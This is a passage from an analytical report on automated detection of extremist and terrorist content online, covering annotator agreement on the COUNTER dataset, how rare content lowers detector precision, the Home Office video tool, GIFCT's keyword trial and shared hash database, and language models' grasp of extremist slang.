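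Mattheis judged the texts by what amounts to a fourth definition, instead of applying the three being compared. She called a text extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist figures or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. Four of the ten texts for Berger's definition were hate speech without such a narrative. Berger counts verbal attacks on an out-group as hostile action, so Gemma may have applied his definition correctly to some of those texts and still been marked wrong.

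Another four of the 30 documents concerned local politics outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis could not classify them without more context. The models had no context at all, and their prompt told them to use only the document's content and ignore its source and author. This keeps the experiment clean, but the British guidance depends on intent and repeated behaviour, which a single text cannot establish. A classifier that reads single posts can therefore apply the wording of the UK government's definition but cannot assess whether a post meets the guidance.

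Of the ten extremist texts, nine were right-wing and one left-wing. None of the 30 documents carried a jihadist narrative, and only one, a news story, dealt with jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove jihadist material more thoroughly because official lists of designated terrorist groups mostly name jihadist organisations. They add that Dolma's choice of sources could also explain the absence. The fact that the collection is in English could explain it too. Finding no jihadist narratives in 30 documents is also consistent with a true share of up to about 10%.

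### How COUNTER got its labels

Arguments about definitions would matter less if trained readers agreed on which posts are extremist. COUNTER, the multilingual dataset, provides the most detailed public evidence on whether they do. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) describes how a contractor gathered the posts by keyword from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and the message board 4chan. The dataset has 2,499 items in Arabic and 2,650 each in English and French, posted between July 2015 and April 2023.

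*Cloaked Classifiers* (Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with different kinds of material in each of its three languages. The English posts come from places such as Telegram and forums where radical groups promote their movements. The French ones are mainly comments on social media, and the Arabic ones are mostly religious texts about jihadism. Far-right content dominates in English and French. Any difference between the languages may therefore come from differences in ideology or website.

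Each post has two main labels. The radicalisation label has six levels:

1. no radical content
2. expressing radical views
3. using radical propaganda
4. association with a radical group
5. dehumanising other people
6. calling for action against them

The second label, "call for action", grades how strongly a post urges people to act, in five degrees from "negative" to "very high". This is more informative than a yes or no because a moderator can treat a slogan differently from an incitement. But the six levels do not really form a single scale. A post can share a group's propaganda and dehumanise its enemies at once, and an annotator who has to choose one level must decide which matters more.

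The contractor labelled everything first, following set guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive. Annotators apply one written view instead of their own opinions. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own judgement, and the labels serve as a survey of what people think.

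Riabi and colleagues knew little about how the contractor had worked, so they had two linguists label some of the posts again. They gave the linguists the contractor's description of the task and deliberately left it short on detail so that the linguists' own views would show. Both women are native French speakers with master's degrees. One is in her late twenties, North African and a practising Muslim; the other is in her early forties, European and Catholic. They relabelled 2,624 French posts and 921 English ones, but no Arabic. Most of COUNTER's jihadist material is in Arabic, so nobody outside the contractor's team has checked the labels on most of the jihadist material, which is what most detectors in this field were built to find.

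The annotators also replaced the names of private people with invented ones of a similar sound and origin, but kept those of public figures. This hardly affected the detectors. The English one, for example, scored a macro-F1 of 64.63 out of 100 with the original names and 65.46 with the invented ones.

### What kappa measures

The obvious way to compare annotators is to count how often they choose the same label. But if extremist posts are rare, two people who label nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without trying. Kappa corrects for this:

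κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts, each marks 10 as extremist, and they give the same label to 90. They agree that 5 posts are extremist and 85 are harmless, but each rejects half of what the other called extremist. If each had picked 10 posts at random, they would both have said "extremist" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had marked 50 posts as extremist, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

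Real data show the same effect. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but the average kappa was 0.25, partly because scams were rare. Kappa was 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators. For the contractor and the two linguists who labelled COUNTER, it came out as follows:

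| | Radicalisation level | Call for action |
|---|---|---|
| French (2,624 posts) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| English (921 posts) | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The French agreement figures resemble those for hate speech. Agreement on calls to action in English is close to chance, which is worrying because platforms and police most want to find these posts. Both linguists are fluent in English, but it is their second language, and they found the English posts far cruder and more violent than the French ones. If nearly every post is violent, it is harder to tell which ones urge someone to act.

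On French calls to action, the older linguist agreed more with the contractor (0.63) than with the other linguist (0.42), so the disagreement was not simply between the linguists and the contractor. The annotators were evidently careful and disagreed about radicalism in particular, since on the project's other task, marking the names of people and organisations, they reached a kappa of 0.91 in French and 0.83 in English on samples of 100 sentences.

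The low figures somewhat overstate the conflict, because these kappas give a difference of one level the same weight as a difference of five. Some apparent disagreements may also be two correct answers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed the cases where their answers differed. They had originally chosen identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disputes came from different readings of a comment, which the annotators often accepted as reasonable. Nobody has sorted COUNTER's disagreements in this way, and Riabi and colleagues leave it to future work.

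### The same detector with a different answer key

A detector's developers need one correct label per post, so they must combine the three annotators' opinions. The simplest way is a majority vote, with ties settled at random. Riabi and colleagues also used MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is.

MACE treats every post as having a true label, which each annotator either knows or guesses. Since the true labels are unknown, it gives annotators a high reliability score if their answers often match the others' and a low score if they are often alone. It then recalculates the most likely label for each post, giving more weight to the reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If three annotators choose three different levels, a majority vote has to be settled at random, whereas MACE will usually choose the answer of the annotator with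 the highest reliability score. The method is good at catching careless annotators, but it can't distinguish them from an annotator who alone recognises a coded phrase, because both are often outvoted.

A French detector trained on the contractor's labels for calls to action scored a macro-F1 of 65.65 when the team tested it against the contractor's labels, 52.57 against the majority vote and 50.25 against the MACE labels. The detector and the test posts were the same each time, so changing the test labels alone lowered the score by as much as 15 points, far more than the differences between models that researchers usually report as progress.

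Training on the MACE labels did not solve the problem. That detector scored 57.92 against the MACE labels and 53.21 against the contractor's. Riabi and colleagues suggest that the contractor's labels are more uniform and perhaps stricter, which would make them easier to learn. A higher score may then mean only that one labeller was more predictable, so comparing detectors by their scores makes little sense unless they are tested against the same labels.

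The size of the errors matters too. Riabi and colleagues trained another version of their model to predict a number on the scale instead of a category. Its macro-F1 in French was much lower, at 53.15, but its errors fell on neighbouring levels. The ordinary classifier was right more often but occasionally made much larger errors. The version that predicts a number could therefore be the better choice for ranking a moderator's queue.

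### A bias test with invented people

Riabi and colleagues also tested whether their detectors treated some groups worse than others. Real posts seldom reveal an author's religion or job, so the team wrote profiles of fictional authors, with traits such as age, gender, ethnicity, religion, political view and occupation, and had a language model without safety training write posts for each profile. The two linguists labelled the posts. The team then compared the detectors' accuracy across groups and found large differences by nationality, ethnicity, religion and political view, with the largest differences in the detector that performed best overall.

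They also calculated two standard fairness measures. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of posts that the detector calls harmless. In English it was 0.46, or 46 percentage points, for ethnicity and 0.06 for gender. The equalised odds difference uses the correct labels and is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often the detector clears harmless posts and the other in how often it wrongly clears radical ones. It was 0.68 for ethnicity and 0.05 for gender.

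The test can't establish that a working system would have a gap of 68 points, which would be alarming. Both measures compare the best-treated group with the worst, so one very small group can produce a huge gap by chance, and African Americans made up only 1% of the English set. The profiles also often specified extreme opinions. If the language model wrote more violent posts for one ethnicity than for another, the detector should call fewer of that group's posts harmless, but under demographic parity that would count as unequal treatment. Equalised odds avoids this problem but relies on the linguists' labels, and their agreement on calls to action in a sample of these English posts was 0.40 (kappa).

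The posts were also odd. The linguists noticed that they sometimes relied heavily on stereotyped keywords, and one profile describes a Jewish nurse in Toronto who supports the Ku Klux Klan. The results also depend on the measure. Accuracy varied a lot with political view, but political view showed some of the smallest gaps on the two fairness measures. Accuracy covers all five degrees of a call to action, while the fairness measures count only whether the detector cleared the post. The test is useful for finding weaknesses to check with real posts, but it can't show how a detector would treat real Muslims or conservatives.

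### Who does the labelling, and what it does to them

In related work, experts agree with one another somewhat more than ordinary annotators do. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.63 among experts and 0.54 among paid online workers on whether parts of a discussion targeted somebody inappropriately. The gap is modest, and people with the same training may share the same blind spots.

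An annotator's knowledge of the setting probably matters more than their job title. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators said that jargon and unfamiliar national politics made posts harder to interpret, and that regular group meetings helped. An expert on American white nationalism may be little help in labelling posts from a Telegram channel about Mali. Such knowledge is also expensive. Riabi and colleagues estimate that their annotation took twelve months of one person's work and cost €72,000, excluding supervision and overheads. That helps explain why so many teams use students or crowd workers, or do no checking at all.

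Labelling extremist content can also harm annotators. Those who worked on COUNTER found some of the posts close to traumatising, and Riabi and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the annotators' well-being. The institute provided a mental health professional and began assessing the effects with surveys about as detailed as those used for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Locating Risk* (2025) cites studies of people who review or label harmful content that found secondary trauma, burnout, PTSD and changes in their own beliefs. Changes in belief are a particular concern when the material is propaganda, because it is designed to persuade.

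It is unclear how common such harm is. *AURA* (2024) notes that there is little direct evidence on professional content workers, so researchers have extrapolated from journalists, emergency dispatchers and others who witness traumatic scenes. Precautions are still sensible. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting daily exposure, letting annotators opt out, and sharing difficult material across a team. For *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, annotators received only 50 items a day and had a daily 15-minute well-being session.

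These limits slow the work. At 50 posts a day, one person would need 53 working days to read COUNTER's English posts once. But distress slows the work too. The annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* were willing to work fewer hours on toxic content, and found it less draining when positive content was mixed in. A detection dataset needs many harmless posts anyway, so mixing them into each day's batch adds no work.

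### Fixed rules or recorded disagreement?

The best evidence for fixed guidelines is an experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They split 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group gave personal opinions, and agreement among its members, measured by kappa, was 0.20. The second followed detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third received only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, no better than the first.

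The tweets concerned hate speech. If the result also holds for extremism, annotators given the definition by Berger, Schmid or the UK government, each about a paragraph long, will mostly follow their own opinions. The choice of definition will then matter less than the pages of examples and borderline cases that should accompany it.

Fixed rules suit a platform because it has to enforce one policy on everybody. Outsiders can read the rules and object to them, and when annotators disagree, developers know that someone made a mistake or that the rules have a gap. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which rule justified each label. A platform could then tell users which rule led it to remove their post, and developers could find every label that depended on a bad rule.

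Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the guidelines said that any mention of jihad is extremist, annotators could apply them with a kappa near 1 and mislabel thousands of sermons. Guidelines also don't remove the influence of annotators' backgrounds. The annotators for *POLAR* (2025), a multilingual dataset on political polarisation, had standard guidelines in every language, but culture and politics still affected how they interpreted them, and some terms had no equivalent elsewhere. The team argues that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the posts.

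The main argument for keeping each annotator's answer instead of merging them is that a majority vote discards the minority's view, and the minority may be the one person who knows that a phrase is an ordinary prayer. Collecting enough answers is difficult, though. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* cites earlier work that calls for large numbers of judgements on each item from high-quality annotators. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that recruited 641 people but could show them only 15 examples. COUNTER has three opinions per French post, which is enough to show that people disagree but far too few to establish what French Muslims, or French people generally, regard as radical. Its low kappas are also not a fair measure of the linguists who annotated it, because the team had encouraged them to use their own judgement.

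The case for detailed, published rules is stronger when software removes posts or reports people, because people can't meaningfully appeal a decision based only on a survey of opinions. Developers who follow such rules can still keep every annotator's label at no extra cost. If trained annotators who have read the same rules still disagree about a post, a platform has a good reason to send similar posts to a human reviewer, however high the classifier's score.

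## How accurate are the detectors on real traffic?

A platform can send doubtful posts to human reviewers only if the detector flags few enough for them to read. The number of false alarms depends on the detector's error rate and on how rare terrorist material is on the platform, and test sets usually contain a far higher share of it than real traffic does. A video detector that the British government announced in February 2018, with figures that sounded close to perfect, illustrates the difference.

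### The Home Office's video detector

ASI Data Science, now called Faculty, built the tool with £600,000 of government money, according to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*. The tool checks a video's pictures and sound for signs of Islamic State propaganda, and a platform can run it on each upload before anyone sees the video. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* reported that in tests the tool could detect 94% of the group's propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and that only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos would need human review.

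The 94% is the tool's recall. The 99.995% is its true negative rate, according to Faculty's own case study, techUK's *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022). That is the share of harmless videos the tool correctly passes, not its accuracy across all videos. It wrongly flags the other 0.005% of harmless videos, or 50 in a million.

Those 50 videos are therefore all mistakes. Reviewers would also have to watch the correctly flagged videos, because they can't tell which flags are wrong until they look. The Home Office and ASI admitted this to Channel 4's fact-checkers. Faculty still repeated the error in a case study four years later, claiming that a platform with five million uploads a day would have only about 250 flagged videos to review. That figure includes only the expected false alarms. If one upload in 10,000 were propaganda, reviewers would have another 470 to watch.

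The false positive rate comes from a random sample of videos, most of which look nothing like Islamic State propaganda. The rate can be much higher for videos that do. Suppose that a million uploads include 10,000 about the war in Syria, and that all 50 wrong flags fall on those. The false positive rate for videos about Syria would then be 0.5%, a hundred times the published rate. ASI said it had tested the tool on examples likely to trick it, but the government's figure does not come from that test. John Gibson of ASI told Channel 4 that he did not know whether the tool flagged footage of the Syrian conflict more often, though the company had trained it intensively to prevent this. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, whose own videos YouTube's software had wrongly removed, was sceptical.

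The 94% recall figure may also not hold for other kinds of video, such as a supporter's phone recording or another jihadist group's videos. ASI trained the tool on more than 1,000 videos, which Gibson described as a canon of official or quasi-official releases from Islamic State's media agencies. These are professionally made and probably resemble one another more than home-made videos do.

The Home Office intended the tool for small platforms that could not afford to build their own. According to techUK, however, its main users have been law enforcement agencies, and Faculty has extended it to cover al-Qaeda's videos, audio, images and text. Police probably get better precision from it than a platform would, because they tend to examine material that somebody already suspects. The case study repeats the 2018 test figures and includes no results from police work.

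### How rarity lowers precision

Three numbers determine what share of a detector's flags are right:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all items that the detector rightly flags, and the bottom line is the share that it flags at all. With the Home Office's figures, a million videos would give these results:

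| Base rate | Propaganda videos | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows, but its precision falls because there is less propaganda to find while the number of harmless videos hardly changes. A small site swamped by Islamic State supporters might be near the top of the table, and a general video platform nearer the bottom. For comparison, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that at least 1 in 2,000 documents in their sample of web text was extremist, a wider category than terrorist propaganda.

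Whether 16% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a video is flagged. Reviewers would need to watch about 59 of every million videos, which is manageable. If the platform blocked flagged uploads automatically, about five out of six blocked videos would be harmless. The Home Office promoted the tool partly as a way to stop propaganda before it reached the internet, and that use needs much higher precision than a review queue does.

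Rarity also makes recall very hard to measure on real traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a tool with 94% recall misses six propaganda videos in every million videos. Reviewers would have to watch about 167,000 unflagged videos to find one of them. Developers therefore measure recall on a prepared collection of known propaganda, and the result is reliable only if the propaganda people are uploading now resembles that collection.

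A much smaller share of flags is correct when the target is a person. If an agency screens a million people for 100 who support a terrorist group, using a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it will find 90 of the supporters and wrongly flag 9,999 other people. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people flagged would be supporters. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, more than a hundred times lower.

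If a second classifier had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, running it on the 10,089 flagged people would leave 81 supporters and about 100 others. But two classifiers trained on similar data will often be wrong about the same people, such as a researcher who follows Islamic State accounts. An investigator could gather different evidence, but would have to look into roughly 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

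### Requiring several signals at once

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies cooperate, tried combining weak signals in March and April 2022. It wanted to find posts connected with an attack while it was happening, especially those by the attacker or an accomplice. The signals were lists of keywords: names and slogans of jihadist or white supremacist groups, expressions of support, words for mass violence, and words such as "breaking" that suggest something is happening now.

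GIFCT collected 82,440 public posts using these lists. It then kept only the 1,078 that combined an extremist keyword with one for violence and one for immediacy, but most of those were still irrelevant. Among 511 news items with a white supremacist keyword, about 18% concerned a relevant incident or threat, and most of these were reports of arrests and trials. Several of the irrelevant items were car reviews, because "AWD" can mean either the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division or all-wheel drive, and reviewers sometimes compare cars to bombers.

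The trial found no post by a white supremacist attacker or accomplice. GIFCT alerted its members to ten jihadist attacks during the same weeks, and four of them appeared in the collected data. Requiring extra signals could not have helped find the other six, because each added condition can only remove posts. The jihadist keywords also worked less well than the white supremacist ones, because many are common in ordinary Arabic and in religious writing.

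Keywords are a crude signal, and GIFCT lacked the account histories and other internal data that platforms have. A platform could combine stronger signals, such as a match with known propaganda and a connection to a banned account. Even then, reducing false alarms would usually mean missing more posts.

### High scores on balanced tests

Academic test sets seldom resemble real traffic. *RADAR#* (2025) describes a detector for Arabic tweets that combines AraBERT, a transformer trained on Arabic text, with a program that picks out telling phrases and their order. The detector reached 98% accuracy and an F1 of 97% on Aldera and colleagues' dataset of 89,816 Arabic tweets from 2011 to 2021, 56% of which are extremist.

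An accuracy of 98% means 20 mistakes in 1,000 tweets. If half are false alarms, the detector wrongly flags 10 of the 440 harmless tweets among them, or 2.3%. *RADAR#* cites an estimate that 3.2% of Arabic tweets contain potentially radical content. At that rate, about 59% of the detector's flags would be right. If only one tweet in 1,000 were extremist, only about 4% of its flags would be right.

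The test does have strengths. Its harmless tweets also deal with politics and religion, so they are harder to tell apart from extremist ones than random tweets would be, and Arabic speakers with a background in security studies checked the labels. The developers also adapted their software to Arabic grammar, for instance by preserving religious terms that standard processing would have reduced to their roots. When they left out this step, false positives rose, particularly on religious tweets that were not extremist. Better language processing can therefore help protect devout users from being wrongly flagged.

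The acronym Daesh appears more often in the extremist tweets than in the others, although Magdy and colleagues had found that most people who use it oppose Islamic State. The keywords for collecting the tweets included hostile phrases such as "infidels of Daesh", so the extremist category may contain many angry attacks on the group. Some of those attacks may well be extremist themselves, but a detector that learns to associate the acronym with extremism is likely to flag some of Islamic State's critics.

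The dataset has also become too easy to show much progress. An earlier BERT model had already reached 97.49% accuracy on it, and a much more complicated detector improved on that by only half a percentage point.

### New words and old training data

Even a test set with a realistic share of extremist posts goes out of date as language and events change. Reviewers will notice if the classifier starts flagging more harmless posts, but they can easily miss the propaganda it has stopped flagging because they only check flagged posts. Those flags may all be correct, so precision can stay high while recall falls sharply.

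Extremist forums are hard for detectors because their members constantly invent words. *IYKYK* ("if you know, you know") draws on 19.4 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels. The researchers used software to pick 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Specialists in the rhetoric of these groups then judged which words would make them suspect a stranger belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

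Llama 3.3 recognised these words best, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Much of the difference arose because Incels users build words from a few recurring pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which a model can detect without having learned what the whole word means. When the researchers excluded words with the seven most common pieces, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

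Defining the words was harder without context. When Llama was given only a word from Incels and a general explanation of in-group language, it defined the word correctly 44.7% of the time. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, it was right 90.3% of the time. Under the same conditions, it was right only 73.5% of the time for words from Stormfront, probably because Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from the surrounding text.

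The mistakes can be serious. One Incels post describes a film in which some people are "roping", meaning killing themselves, and others are "going ER", meaning committing a mass murder like Elliot Rodger's, which targeted women. Llama translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as being in extreme distress or rage. A moderator who relied on that translation would not know that the post mentioned killing.

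These results suggest that a good model can learn new slang quickly if somebody notices the word and supplies examples. But when models had to judge whether a word was in-group language, showing them posts from the forum raised recall and lowered precision, possibly because the models treated the source of the posts as evidence. Members also use slang to discuss exercise and films, so recognising it is not enough to identify extremist content.

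*IYKYK* pooled posts from several years, so it does not measure how fast a detector loses accuracy, but it does offer a partial remedy for unfamiliar language. The researchers trained a smaller language model further on the forum posts before training it to classify the COUNTER dataset. In English, the best macro-F1 rose from 64.6 to 69.0 for calls to action and from 56.4 to 62.1 for the level of radicalisation. These are the best results from a dozen variants each, so they overstate the gains a little. Posts from Incels improved the scores even though COUNTER consists mainly of jihadist and far-right material. The model may have learned something that extremist movements have in common, or it may just have become better at processing hostile internet English.

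### Should detectors judge single posts?

Four of the researchers behind that study think the task itself is badly designed. In *Pathways to Radicalisation*, Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) argue that radicalisation is a change in a person over time, so a program that sorts single posts into "extremist" and "not extremist" misses it. The meaning of a post also depends on the conversation, the images and videos around it, recent events and the norms of the forum. On Incels, for example, the forum allows members to celebrate the news of a mass shooting but not to encourage one, and it changed its written rules 18 times in March 2022 alone. Detection can also make the language on a forum change faster, because users adopt new words to get past filters.

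Talat and colleagues recommend following how users' language changes over months, modelling who influences whom, and including audio and video. They also recommend testing models on whether they can predict later events, such as how long a user stays in an extremist community, and not only against fixed labels.

Talat and colleagues are right that many posts can't be judged alone, but their position paper contains no experiment to show that a detector makes fewer mistakes when it also has users' networks, videos and years of posts. Following users also changes the target from posts to people, where the low base rate makes false positives hardest to avoid. And it requires a history of everyone in the data, including those who never become extremists. Talat and colleagues recognise that such research is close to surveillance and recommend collecting no more data than necessary, which is difficult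 to reconcile with models that need this much context.

A platform could get part of the benefit with much less data by running a classifier on single posts first, then retrieving the surrounding conversation only for the posts it flags. This would remove some false positives, but it would still miss extremist posts that look harmless on their own.

### How well do language models classify?

The most useful recent comparison of old and new methods covers English hate speech, some of it from extremist groups and forums. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares six models trained on the same datasets. The table gives the macro-F1 of three of them: Delta TF-IDF, which weights individual words by how well they separate the categories; RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT; and gpt-oss-20b, an open large language model from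 OpenAI.

| Dataset | Delta TF-IDF | RoBERTa | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab and Reddit posts | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| Stormfront sentences | 0.558 | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| Tweets with implicit hate | 0.412 | 0.480 | 0.483 |

Switching from weighted words to transformers produced the biggest improvement, on the Stormfront sentences. Switching from RoBERTa to a large language model added at most 0.01. The word-based method was 89.7% accurate on Stormfront, but a detector that flagged nothing would have been about 89% accurate.

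Every model did poorly at detecting implicit hate, which is expressed through hints and stereotypes instead of slurs. The best macro-F1 without special techniques was 0.490. Nge and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the language, which is surely part of the explanation, but another of their measures suggests that something else was also wrong. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Delta TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.312. Subtle language should push a model's AUC towards 0.5, not far below it, so there may have been a fault in the labels or in how the team divided or scored the data. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well language models can detect implicit hate.

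Giving more weight to the rare category raised gpt-oss-20b's macro-F1 on these tweets, which counts both categories equally, to 0.566. However, its overall accuracy fell from 75.7% to 69.5%.

Many other studies do not fully cover the hard cases. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 hate speech detection studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report on fairness as earlier ones. A high average score in most of this literature is therefore little evidence of how well a detector handles coded posts or which groups it treats badly.

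Comparisons across languages are even less certain. *RADAR#* cites a 2024 system that used GPT-3.5 to turn Arabic text into numbers for ordinary classifiers. It reached 83% accuracy, compared with 98% for the specialised detector. The gap may come from the model, the data or the labelling, and large language models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5.

### Which errors will better models fix?

Better models should misread posts less often. The models in *IYKYK* date from 2024 or earlier, and gpt-oss-20b is small compared with the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores above probably understate what a company could achieve today. Models that can learn a new term from a few posts also reduce the damage from drift, because developers don't have to retrain them each time the vocabulary changes.

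Improving a detector also raises its precision on rare content, but the improvement has to be very large. If the Home Office's tool made half as many false alarms, its precision at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise from 16% to 27%. To reach 90%, it would have to make about one false alarm per million harmless videos, a fifty-fold improvement. Even if it made no false alarms in testing, its developers would need to run it on about three million harmless videos to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in a million.

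Disagreement among annotators, as happened with COUNTER, also limits what a test can show. Above a certain score, developers can't tell whether a new model classifies posts more accurately or just reproduces the annotators' habits more closely. To find out, they would have to collect the posts on which the model and the labels differ and have experts judge them again without knowing which answer was the model's.

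Even a better model can't recover information that is missing from the post. Suppose that 100 accounts upload the same Islamic State image with the same neutral caption, and that 30 belong to recruiters and 70 to journalists and researchers. A model given only the post has to treat all 100 alike. If it flags them, 70% of those flags are wrong, and if it doesn't, it misses every recruiter. A less capable model that also had the accounts' earlier posts would probably do better than the best model without them, and so would a human reviewer who opened the profiles. Dong (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, calls for research on how people and language models can work together to find extremist content with less effort and fewer mistakes. For posts like these, that research may help more than raising a model's macro-F1 by another point.

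## What do platforms remove, and what do they remove by mistake?

On the largest platforms, software finds nearly all the terrorist material before people do, though a human reviewer can open a profile and see who posted an image. Facebook removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda in the first three months of 2020, and automated systems had flagged 99.3% of them before any user did, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*.

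Platforms combine hash matching, classifiers and human review. When a reviewer confirms that a new video is propaganda, the company can add its hash to a list and block later copies, which can spare reviewers thousands of further decisions. If the reviewer is wrong, the same process can remove thousands of harmless posts.

### What a hash reveals about a file

A cryptographic hash identifies an exact file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns any file into a 64-character code, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Two different files almost never share a code, so a match is near-certain proof that the files are identical. But an extremist group's supporter can evade the check by trimming a second from a video.

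A perceptual hash is a code that describes roughly what a picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a 64-digit code. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their codes differ. Unrelated pictures will differ in about half the positions, while a recompressed copy might differ from the original in only one or two. If the platform accepts up to six differences as a match, it will also catch a copy with a small logo in the corner. Real systems work on the same principle but use longer codes and better calculations.

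Perceptual hashes tolerate small edits to a file and fail mainly on large ones, such as heavy cropping. They will therefore also match a news programme that shows the same still under its own logo. Human Rights Watch wrote that any edit lets a file evade hash filtering, but that is true only of cryptographic hashes.

Cryptographic and perceptual hashes also differ in how much they reveal about a file. A person who lacks the file can learn nothing about its content from a cryptographic hash, but anyone with a list of these hashes can check whether a phone contains the listed files, as police in Xinjiang have done. A perceptual hash keeps a rough pattern of light and dark, which might yield a blurred impression of the picture but never a watchable video. Because hashes reveal so little, they protect privacy, but outsiders could not find the mistakes in a list of hashes just by reading it.

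### The database that companies share

GIFCT, the industry body that ran the keyword trial, also runs a database through which its members share hashes. The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, 123,500 more than a year earlier, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). These hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item has about six hashes on average, probably because altered copies circulate. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) also gave a figure of 408,000 items, so most of the new hashes may belong to versions of older items.

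At first, GIFCT's database accepted only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and live-streamed the attack. That year, GIFCT began to accept footage that attackers make of their own violence. It later added manifestos and branded propaganda. A file can now qualify because of the group behind it, the attack it shows or the behaviour it represents.

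About 92% of the hashes in the database have a behavioural label. Of these, three quarters are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 16% as graphic violence, 6% as recruitment and instruction, and 2% as credible threats. Glorification depends more on the labeller's judgement than the other categories do, so the largest category also has the least certain labels.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement may use the database. GIFCT lists 23 services that use it or are connecting to it, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Dropbox. TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025 but is not yet on that list. X, a founding member, left the same year.

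Suppose a Syrian activist films an air strike, an Islamic State channel reposts the film with its logo, and a GIFCT member company adds a hash of the repost to the shared list as propaganda. The activist's original differs only by the logo, so it will match on every service that uses the list. Under GIFCT's procedure, a platform that finds a match sends it to a reviewer, who applies that platform's own rules. Human Rights Watch thought small companies would probably skip this step and remove matches automatically, because they cannot afford to check each one. The activist could then appeal to each platform separately, but winning one appeal would not delete the hash.

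Members can give feedback on each other's hashes, and the company that submitted a hash may withdraw it in response. But only about 2% of the hashes have any feedback. Nearly all of it agrees with the label, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so this can't give an error rate for the rest. Labels also get harder to check over time because companies delete the original files when their retention periods expire. In July 2020, 16 civil society organisations complained to GIFCT that people whose posts were wrongly removed because of the database had no remedy.

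### Alerts instead of hashes

The Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP) emails platforms links to terrorist content, and each platform decides what to do about it. Analysts at Tech Against Terrorism, which helps companies and governments counter terrorist use of the internet, find and verify the content with help from automated monitoring. The organisation launched TCAP in November 2020 with support from the Canadian government. Its *Transparency Report* also lists GIFCT and the governments of Spain, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters.

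By the end of 2024, Tech Against Terrorism had identified more than 55,000 web addresses, sent over 34,000 alerts and included 54 terrorist entities in the system. The material is often easy to find. In one 30-day exercise, the organization located 10,000 addresses using keyword searches and expert checks.

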